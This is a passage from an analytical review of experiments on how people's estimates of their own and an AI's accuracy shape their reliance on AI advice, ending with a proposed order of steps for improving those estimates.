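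*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives an idea of how much people could gain. Participants answered law school admission questions, saw a language model's advice and could then revise their answers. Their first answers were right 36.0% of the time. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%. So on about 26% of all questions, the model was right and the person's first answer was wrong. On the remaining 38%, both were wrong.

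Some researchers use "appropriate reliance" only when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis point out that under this definition, someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends is only complying with it. Ben would not be relying appropriately on the 68% AI, even though he makes the best choice for someone who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

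The AI can supply some of the missing information by stating how confident it is in each answer. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, derive the best way to use these ratings. A person should follow the AI when its confidence is high enough to make it more likely to be right than she is, and otherwise keep her own answer. Suppose she has a 50% chance of being right on every question. By their formula, she would be right 68% of the time with an AI that has 68% accuracy but gives uninformative confidence ratings. She would be right 72% of the time with an AI that has only 62% accuracy but rates a right answer above a wrong one in 90% of pairs. The less accurate AI is more useful because its ratings help her see when to ignore it. The formula assumes that people judge their own chances correctly and make the best use of the AI's ratings. In an experiment in which people judged the colours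 of moving dots, more informative ratings improved their decisions.

### The first direct test

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overestimate their performance use an AI's advice differently. The analysis covered 249 people, who answered logical reasoning questions with four options each. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They did this for two sets of six questions, with four other questions in between. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set.

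After each set, participants gave a retrospective estimate of their aided accuracy: how many of the six they had got right "after receiving AI advice". They earned £0.10 for each right answer but nothing for an accurate estimate. He and colleagues then grouped them by whether they had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first set.

| First six questions | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
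|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 70% | 69% | 59% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

The 101 people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer less often. When their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it only 27% of the time, compared with 58% among people who estimated correctly. This under-reliance lowered their scores.

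The last row is harder to explain, because overestimators kept the fewest right answers. People who think too highly of their own reasoning should hold on to their right answers as well as their wrong ones. Overestimators seem to have been worse at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, not just more stubborn. However, the AI was wrong on only two questions per set, so each person's figure depends on two questions at most.

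The grouping is also a problem, because the researchers divided people by estimate minus score, and reliance on the AI affects the score. Suppose everyone would get three of the six questions right without the AI and estimates a score of four. People who always follow the AI get four right and count as estimating correctly, while people who never follow it get three right and count as overestimating. The overestimators then rely less on the AI, although both groups rate themselves the same.

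The same problem affects a second analysis, in which He and colleagues compared the 63 highest scorers with the 63 lowest. Of the lowest scorers, 73% overestimated their scores, compared with 11% of the highest. The lowest scorers' final answers matched the AI's 46% of the time, compared with 75% for the highest scorers. The researchers take this as evidence that the Dunning-Kruger effect leads to under-reliance. But when the AI is right on four of six questions, people who reject its advice will often end up among the lowest scorers, whether or not they overestimate their scores.

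A better test would use people's estimates for the first set to predict how often they switch in the second. The error on the first set would then not depend on the switching it is supposed to explain. The researchers have published their data, so others could run this test on the 125 people who received no tutorial.

### The tutorial

For the other 124 participants, the four questions between the two sets served as a tutorial. After each one, they saw the right answer alongside the AI's and their own. If their answer was wrong, they also read an explanation of why, and of what made the right answer correct. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions.

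He and colleagues looked at the 87 people in this group who had misjudged their score on the first set. Their average absolute error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but their use of the advice changed in opposite directions.

| | Overestimated at first (50 people): before → after | Underestimated at first (37 people): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
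| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

None of the improvements among overestimators met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but the underestimators' declines in accuracy and in both kinds of correct choice did. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made underestimators too sure of themselves, or that seeing the AI's mistakes put them off using it. Either effect should have made them switch to its answers less often, but they switched about as often as before, on questions where they shouldn't have.

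A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. Luck probably raised many underestimators' scores on the first set and lowered many overestimators' scores, so both groups' scores should move towards the overall average of 57% on a new set, even without a tutorial. The average absolute error should also shrink, because the analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

To measure how much of the change the tutorial caused, researchers would have to compare these people with others who made the same errors but received no tutorial. He et al. instead compared everyone who had a tutorial with everyone who didn't, and found no reliable effect on accuracy or reliance in the second set. They think the benefit to overestimators and the harm to underestimators cancelled out, but the result could also mean that the tutorial had little effect on anyone. The experiment therefore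 suggests that such tutorials might harm people who underestimate themselves, but doesn't show that they do.

The researchers also calculate that better self-assessment accounts for 59% of the overestimators' gain in accuracy. This figure is not very informative, because a higher score automatically shrinks the overestimate if the estimate stays the same.

Participants also answered a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. People who underestimated, overestimated or correctly estimated their scores reported about the same level of trust, although they differed in how often they followed the AI. The tutorial did not change reported trust, which averaged 3.00 out of 5 before it and 3.02 after. The only reliable predictor of reported trust was people's general tendency to trust automated systems, which did not predict how they used the advice.

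### Under-reliance without overestimating oneself

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) included a question that the earlier experiment did not. Its 234 participants judged whether reviews in two sets of ten were deceptive, and estimated both their own score with advice and how many of the AI's recommendations were correct.

| Out of 10 | Average estimate, first and second set | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendations | 5.8 and 5.8 | 8 |
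| Own final answers | 6.6 and 6.4 | 6.4 on average |

People can accurately estimate their score with AI help and still rely on the AI too little. Participants judged their own scores almost perfectly on average but underestimated the AI's by more than two questions. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 31% of the time, and they were 16 percentage points less accurate than if they had copied its answers. Yet they believed that they did better with its advice than it did by itself.

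The lowest-scoring quarter on the first set estimated that the AI had got 4.7 right and that they had got 6.0 right themselves. The highest-scoring quarter estimated 6.9 for the AI and 7.3 for themselves. Low scorers' estimates were thus 1.3 lower than high scorers' for themselves, but 2.2 lower for the AI. This suggests that low scorers rejected the AI's advice because they underrated it, although rejecting the advice could also have led them to underrate the AI. Nobody had seen the right answers when they made these estimates, so people who often disagreed with the AI may have concluded that it was often wrong.

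### Why the two kinds of overestimate seem to conflict

In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who overestimated their scores followed the AI too little. In the ChatGPT experiments, people also overestimated their scores, but many copied nearly everything. Because both groups overestimated themselves, the contrast does not show, as Koch concludes, that people using AI sometimes underestimate themselves.

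One way to reconcile them is to ask which accuracy people overrate. Someone who overrates her unaided accuracy has a reason to keep her own answers, so she will rely on the AI too little if it is better than she is. Someone who overrates her accuracy with the AI's help may do so because she trusts its answers too much.

The first half follows from the decision rule, but the second half is true only of people who mostly use the AI's answers. If a person does not know which answers to doubt, her estimate of her aided accuracy should be

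share taken from the AI × believed AI accuracy + share of her own × believed own accuracy

Anna submits only her own answers, expecting 75% to be correct, but 50% are. Ben submits only the AI's answers, expecting 85% to be correct, but 68% are. Both overestimate their accuracy with the AI's help, Anna by 25 points because she overestimates her own accuracy and Ben by 17 because he overestimates the AI's. Of the two, only Anna relies on the AI too little.

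In the experiment by He and colleagues, people estimated their accuracy with AI help rather than on their own. Those who overestimated it kept their own answer in about two thirds of disagreements with the AI, so their estimates probably reflected mainly what they thought of their own reasoning. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, many people copied ChatGPT's answers, so their estimates probably reflected mainly what they thought of ChatGPT. This interpretation makes the two findings compatible, but neither experiment can confirm it, because He and colleagues did not ask how accurate people thought they would be alone, and Fernandes and colleagues did not record people's answers before they saw ChatGPT's.

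The ChatGPT users overestimated both their own accuracy and ChatGPT's, but they correctly believed that ChatGPT was more accurate than they were alone. They trusted it too much in that they expected too many right answers, but following it was still better than ignoring it.

### Does confidence change reliance, or reliance confidence?

If the decision rule describes people's behaviour, those who expect to do well alone should use the AI less. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), people estimated how many errors they had made in a logic task, with a reward for accuracy, and could delegate a task to someone else or to a machine. The odds of delegating were about 1.5 times higher for each additional error they thought they had made. This is one of the few results that link a global estimate of unaided performance to reliance. People who thought they had made more errors had in fact made more,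 so their decision to delegate could be reasonable.

Most other studies use local confidence, and the pattern is similar:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they were surest.
- Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 121 people predict whether share prices would rise or fall. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched 42% of the time if their confidence was below the median and 23% of the time if it was above.

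These differences alone are not evidence of under-reliance, because it is sensible for people to keep answers they feel sure of if such answers are usually right. Anna could reach 74% this way.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured how far people's confidence in their first answers was from their accuracy. They argue that an overall self-assessment, of the kind He and colleagues used, is too coarse, because people have to decide case by case whether to follow the AI. In their first study, 94 people guessed whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. The worse the match between confidence and accuracy, the more often people ended up wrong, both when the AI's advice was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

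Skill could explain part of both correlations. People who get many first answers wrong are more likely to be overconfident. They will also have more wrong final answers, which Ma and colleagues use to measure both under-reliance and over-reliance. When the researchers corrected people's confidence in a later experiment, under-reliance fell but over-reliance did not. This is better evidence than the correlations that misplaced confidence causes some under-reliance.

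Experiments also show that people's beliefs about the AI affect how much they rely on it. Takayanagi and colleagues randomly told people that the AI was right either 51% or 80% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, those told 51% switched to its answer 27% of the time, and those told 80% switched 36% of the time. The difference was larger among confident people (16% versus 30%) than among unsure ones (40% versus 45%). The researchers also report that shaping people's self-confidence can improve performance by nearly 50%, but they did not change anyone's confidence. They compared how often confident and unsure people accepted advice, then calculated what would happen if one group behaved like the other.

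Using an AI can in turn change people's confidence in it and in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In a first study of 200 people, those who were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI were more likely to ask for its advice. Afterwards, those who had asked were more confident in the AI, and those who had declined were more confident in themselves. Because participants chose whether to ask, these differences may have come from the kind of people who asked rather than from using the AI.

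In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Advice raised people's confidence in the AI for the event they were planning by about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the abstract, it also raised self-confidence, but average self-confidence did not differ between the groups. The only effect on self-confidence was a weaker link between people's ratings before and after. Advice had no reliable effect on how confident people felt about a later event they planned alone.

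The researchers had secretly deleted some important steps from the AI's plans. People who received these plans wrote more complete plans overall than people who planned alone, but they included 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for those who planned alone. How much they trusted the AI did not predict whether they noticed the missing steps.

When researchers measure people's confidence in an AI only after the task, that confidence is therefore partly a result of having used it. Yu and colleagues suggest that this can become a feedback loop, because people they had assigned to use AI chose it more often on later tasks, even where it saved no time. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to ask for estimates before the advice appears or change the estimates of randomly chosen participants. They could change them with the false feedback that Van Marcke and colleagues used. If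 people told they were among the best then followed an AI less, overrating themselves would be the likely cause.

### How to read a gap

The closest measure of trust here is the gain a person expects from the AI, which is her estimated score with it minus her estimated score without it. Neither estimate measures trust by itself. The table covers common patterns and assumes that researchers know how accurate the AI is on the same questions.

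| Pattern | What it suggests about trust | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Aided score overestimated, nothing else measured | Very little, since the person may overrate herself, the AI or both | Separate estimates for herself alone and for the AI alone, and a record of whose answers she submitted |
| Unaided score overestimated, and she rates herself above a more accurate AI | Too little trust, with a risk of under-reliance | First answers, and how often she switches when she is wrong and the AI is right |
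| AI overestimated, and she rates it above herself although it is less accurate | Too much trust, with a risk of over-reliance | How often she gives up right first answers for wrong advice, and whether she scores lower with the AI than without it |
| AI overestimated, but it really is more accurate than she is | Too much trust in its answers, though following it still helps | Whether her confidence falls on questions where the AI is wrong |
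| Own scores with and without the AI overestimated by the same amount | A correct belief about how much the AI helps | The actual gain, from a control group or a second set of questions without AI |
| Aided score estimated correctly, AI underestimated | Too little trust, despite good knowledge of her own results | Whether she scores lower than the AI alone, and how often she rejects right advice |
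| Aided score underestimated with a very accurate AI | Perhaps doubts about the AI, which need not affect what she does | How often she copies its answers and how often she overrules it |
| No average error in any estimate | A realistic view of the AI's overall accuracy, but not necessarily of single answers | Confidence in each answer, and switching rates for right and wrong advice separately |

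## Ways to make the estimates more accurate

Money alone does little to correct people's estimates. Promising a bonus did not reduce overestimation in the ChatGPT experiments, and small payments helped only slightly when an AI gave wrong advice about film details. Other researchers have given people better information, for example about their own results or how the AI works. This can change people's estimates, their reliance on the AI and their accuracy, but changing one does not guarantee a change in the others.

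### Feedback on confidence

The most direct method is to tell people when their confidence does not match their results. In two studies by Cau and Spano, participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 20 practice questions without AI. After each one, they learned whether they were right and were labeled "overconfident" for a wrong answer given with high confidence, "underconfident" for a right answer given with low confidence, and "well-calibrated" otherwise. This feedback is meant to help people adjust their confidence, so that overconfident people stop dismissing good advice.

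The labels are a crude guide. Someone who is 80% sure of each answer and gets 80% of them right is judging her accuracy correctly, but she would still see "overconfident" after each of the 20% she gets wrong.

Cau and Spano also subtracted each person's accuracy from their average confidence. They called people overconfident if the difference was above 5 percentage points, underconfident if below −5, and well calibrated in between. Of the 128 people in the first study, 116 (90.6%) were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

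A margin of 5 points is only one question out of 20, so a person's label often depends on luck. Someone who has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and is 60% confident has about a 50% chance of being classed as well calibrated, and about a 25% chance each of being classed as overconfident or underconfident. Luck alone would produce roughly as many underconfident people as overconfident ones, so the first study still shows that the group as a whole was overconfident, but the rule is unreliable for any one person. The rule also uses average confidence in single answers rather than a global estimate.

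The second study had 159 people in three equal groups. Everyone received the same feedback during practice, saw a summary of their confidence and accuracy, and then answered 20 more questions. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence after giving a first answer. In the third, a program personalised the advice. In this group, 46 of the 53 people had been overconfident and more confident than the AI. When the AI was at least 75% confident, these people saw its answer immediately, because the researchers wanted them to anchor on it. Otherwise, they saw it only after giving a first answer.

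| | No AI | Advice after a first answer | Personalised advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 62.3% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| Accuracy in the main task | 60.4% | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| Calibration error in practice | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Calibration error in the main task | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Overconfident people, practice → main task | 42 → 44 | 49 → 25 | 49 → 34 |

To calculate the calibration error, the researchers sorted each person's 20 answers into five ranges of confidence. They took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each range and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more answers. An error of 0.19 is an average gap of 19 percentage points. (The paper also gives overall averages of 0.24 and 0.19, which do not fit the figures for the groups.)

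People who worked alone did not become more accurate or better calibrated after the feedback. But nobody practised without feedback, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it. Ma and colleagues, who designed this type of feedback, found that it improved people's confidence ratings. According to Cau and Spano, however, Martin and Mandel (2025) tested two other kinds of feedback and found that neither reduced overconfidence.

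### A higher estimate is not a closer one

Cau and Spano report better global metacognition for people who saw advice after giving a first answer. This means only that these people gave higher estimates when asked about the accuracy "you achieved in the main task".

These people estimated their accuracy 6.6 percentage points higher than people without AI did, and their actual accuracy was 9.9 points higher. Their average signed error (estimated minus actual accuracy) was therefore about 3.3 points lower. This is an improvement if people overestimated their accuracy, but it means the estimates got worse if people underestimated it. Cau and Spano did not compare the estimates with the scores.

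Most of the 6.6-point difference probably had nothing to do with the AI. The same group's estimates were already about 5.3 points higher before practice, when nobody had seen any advice and Cau and Spano asked about the accuracy "you will achieve in the upcoming income prediction task of 20 trials". The change from the first estimate to the second did not differ reliably between groups, and Cau and Spano acknowledge they cannot conclude that the advice changed people's estimates of their overall accuracy.

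In the ChatGPT experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. The first estimates also help explain why. Cau and Spano found that people who rated their AI literacy one point higher on a five-point scale expected their accuracy to be about 11 points higher on the practice questions, which involved no AI, but they were not reliably more accurate. This suggests that some people rate themselves highly on everything, so teaching them more about AI might not correct their estimates.

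### Confidence alignment

People who saw the AI's advice were better calibrated, but they had not necessarily learned to judge themselves. Cau and Spano attribute the difference to *confidence alignment*, the tendency of people's confidence to move towards a partner's.

Cau and Spano report that Li and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in people working with an AI that displayed its confidence. The study tested the AI as an adviser, as a partner whose answer counted if it was more confident than the person, and as the sole decision-maker. When the AI was an adviser, people's confidence in their final answers was closer to the AI's than their initial confidence had been. Their confidence stayed aligned with the AI's when they went back to deciding alone.

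Suppose someone gets 60% of her answers right when she works alone, and the AI's displayed confidence pulls her own confidence halfway towards it.

| Her confidence at first | The AI's confidence | Her confidence afterwards | Error when she works alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 77.5% | falls from +20 to +17.5 points |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | changes from −10 to +2.5 points |
| 80% | 95% | 87.5% | grows from +20 to +27.5 points |

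Her calibration improves in the first two cases and worsens in the third, but she learns nothing about her own ability in any of them.

Several results fit this explanation. Among people who answered once before seeing advice, calibration error fell from 0.16 for first answers to 0.09 for final ones. People who agreed more often with the AI had lower calibration error (a rank correlation of −0.54), and people whose final answers were more often wrong when the AI was right had higher calibration error (0.60).

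The choice of questions also made copying look like good calibration. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 questions in the main task, and its average confidence was 75%. Someone who copied every answer and confidence rating would have had a calibration error of only about 0.05. Even someone who judged her own answers perfectly would usually have had a larger error. If her ratings were spread evenly over the five ranges, each range would contain just four answers, and luck alone would produce an average error of about 0.16.

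Cau and Spano conclude that people accepted the AI's advice indiscriminately, so their accuracy rose mainly because the AI was usually right. Overconfident people who saw advice after a first answer ended up agreeing with the AI on 88% of questions. They were wrong on 11% of the questions the AI got right and 86% of those it got wrong, though they would have got some of the latter wrong anyway. With personalised advice, they agreed with the AI on 80% of questions, and were wrong on 18% of those it got right and 76% of those it got wrong. Cau and Spano planned these analyses only after the main ones, and they call for larger studies to confirm the results.

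### Feedback on how people use the AI

Feedback can also describe how someone works with an AI instead of how well they perform. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 learners practised ten fraction problems. Four of the five groups had a chatbot that explained the method but gave the full answer only on request.

In two of these groups, learners saw a short note after each problem. Each note described what they had asked the chatbot for and which parts of the work that left them to practise, and suggested something to notice next time. The notes were meant to show learners how much of the work they were handing over, without telling them to change.

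Two groups earned more points for doing more of the work themselves, and one of them also received the notes. A correct answer was worth 10 points if the learner asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. After practice, everyone predicted their score on a six-question test without AI and then took it.

| | No AI | AI only | AI and notes | AI and effort points | AI with both |
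|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems with a request for the full answer | | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Average test score out of 6 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Average prediction | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Signed error | −0.93 | −0.53 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.55 |

The notes roughly halved the odds that a learner asked for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). The share of learners who asked for at least one full answer was about the same with the notes alone (38%) as with the plain chatbot (39%). But across all the AI groups, learners who had just asked for a full answer asked for another on the next problem 56% of the time with notes and 70% of the time without them.

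The notes also seem to have improved test scores, by about a third of a question. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with the notes, but the 95% interval runs from 0.98 to 2.33. The result was statistically significant only in the preregistered one-sided test. The effort points had no reliable effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

The notes did not make people's predictions more accurate. The average signed error differed by only 0.03 of a question between learners with and without notes (95% interval about −0.24 to +0.30). Learners who received notes predicted scores about a third of a question higher than those who didn't, but their actual scores were also higher by about that much.

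This is unsurprising, because the notes contained no information about results. The language model that wrote them was instructed never to comment on whether an answer was right. Learners in all five groups also saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they had similar evidence about how well they were doing.

The group with the plain chatbot had the smallest error. It predicted slightly higher scores than people who had no AI and got slightly lower ones. When people underestimate themselves, both differences shrink the error, so the smaller error is not a sign of better self-knowledge either. The groups' errors also did not differ reliably (p = 0.22).

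### Explaining the AI's logic

Explanations of how an AI works may teach people about their own judgement. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an article in *Information Systems Research*, gives the example of a loan officer who learns that an AI gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client. She had paid little attention to this, so she begins to doubt her judgement of new clients and leaves those cases to the AI.

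The article reports two experiments with professionals. In the first, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats, and predictions within 10% of the real price counted as correct. In the second, finance and insurance workers (152 in the final analysis) predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. In each experiment, some participants saw charts of how each feature, such as a flat's living space, raised or lowered the AI's predictions, and the others got no explanation.

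Before the task, everyone then estimated how accurate they would be without the AI. For each flat or loan, they decided whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. They later made predictions for the delegated cases too, so the researchers could measure everyone's unaided accuracy.

| | Estate agents, no explanation | Estate agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
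|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error in points | +43.3 | +29.3 | +11.8 | +4.2 |
| Cases delegated | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
| Result after delegation | off by €335,426 on average | off by €183,929 on average | 63.2% right | 66.0% right |

The explanations reduced overestimation in both experiments, mostly by lowering people's estimates. The estate agents expected to get 43.7% of prices right with an explanation and 54.2% without one. Their actual accuracy was 14.4% with an explanation and 10.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When people overestimate this much, almost anything that lowers their confidence will reduce the average error in their estimates. A more demanding test is whether they become less confident where they are more likely to be wrong.

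In the second experiment, the researchers compared confidence on loans that other people had found easier or harder to judge without AI.

| | Other people's accuracy | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

Confidence fell more on the harder loans, so sensitivity improved a little. But people with explanations were still only 5 points more confident about the easier loans, where they were 34 points more accurate. Their overconfidence on harder loans fell from about 21 points to 15, while underconfidence on easier loans grew from about 11 points to 14.

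Explanations led people to delegate more in both experiments, though in the second the increase was statistically significant only for the harder loans. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy did not change reliably, which suggests that they delegated more because they rated their own accuracy lower. But the estate agents' reported trust in the AI rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale. The researchers estimate that trust explains about 31% of the increase in delegation and better self-assessment about 23%. Both figures are uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not trust or self-assessment.

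Results after delegation also improved, but the AI was so much more accurate than the estate agents that nearly any extra delegation would have helped. Its average error was €113,524, so even the agents with explanations would have done better by delegating every flat. They did seem to choose better which flats to keep, since their average error on those flats was €289,856, compared with €477,712 for agents without explanations.

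The charts might instead have taught the agents to price flats better. To check this, the researchers had each agent decide whether to delegate one flat before seeing its description. Explanations did not improve pricing among agents who kept this flat, which is evidence against learning. But the comparison is imprecise because it involves at most one flat per agent.

The explanations lowered confidence mainly among finance workers who thought the AI's approach differed from their own. Those who saw it as similar hardly changed their estimates. If an AI has learned a misleading pattern, its explanations could therefore make people doubt their own judgement when it is sound. The charts also summarise models that use a few known features, and neither experiment shows whether people would learn as much about themselves from a chatbot's account of its reasoning.

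### Prompts to plan the work

Planning prompts make people think before the AI produces anything. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 knowledge workers to write two professional briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half used panels that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

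The panels led to better briefs, and the advantage persisted in the second brief. People who used the panels also wrote clearer prompts afterwards, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. But they rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding.

Kewenig and colleagues studied writing quality, prompting, recall and people's experience of the work, but not how well people judged their own results. Their findings therefore support using planning prompts to improve the work, but not to improve estimates. Planning prompts might also help with estimates, because someone who has decided what a brief should achieve can judge the draft against that goal. To test this, researchers could ask writers to predict the grade that independent raters will give their work. They would also need to study prompts for checking the draft, since the study's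 panels dealt only with planning.

People with the panels did better work but rated the AI's help lower, so asking people how helpful an AI was is a poor substitute for asking how well they think they did with it.

### A practical order of steps

Anyone who wants to improve estimates in a particular group could proceed as follows.

1. Find out which estimates are wrong (for the person alone, the person with the AI or the AI alone), and in which direction. Lowering confidence brought the estate agents closer to their scores, but it would have made the fraction learners' predictions worse. The tutorial tested by He and colleagues may likewise have harmed people who underestimated themselves.
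2. Tell people how accurate the AI is on this type of question. In the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, this kept people from losing accuracy by following a weak AI. Whether it also improves people's estimates of their own scores is untested, and the figure has to be updated whenever the AI changes.
3. Explain how the AI weighs information, if it is a prediction model with a few known features. Two randomised experiments with professionals support this for estimates, delegation and accuracy. Using it with chatbots remains a proposal.
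4. Ask people for their own answer and confidence before they see the AI's, and display the AI's confidence only if it matches its accuracy on similar questions. This is a proposal based on confidence alignment. It would protect people from absorbing an AI's overconfidence, but no experiment described here shows that it improves global estimates.
5. If people will later have to work without the AI, show them how much of the work they hand over. One experiment supports this for reliance and, less firmly, for later scores, but it found no benefit for estimates. Adding each person's predicted and actual scores to the notes is an obvious next step that still needs a test.
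6. Check the result on new questions, against a randomly chosen group that did not receive the method. Otherwise, regression to the mean can look like improvement. If errors vary as much as they did among ChatGPT users in the second experiment (a standard deviation of 3.3 questions out of 20), it takes about 170 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-question change in average signed error. Researchers should also report the absolute error and the slope, not just the average signed error.
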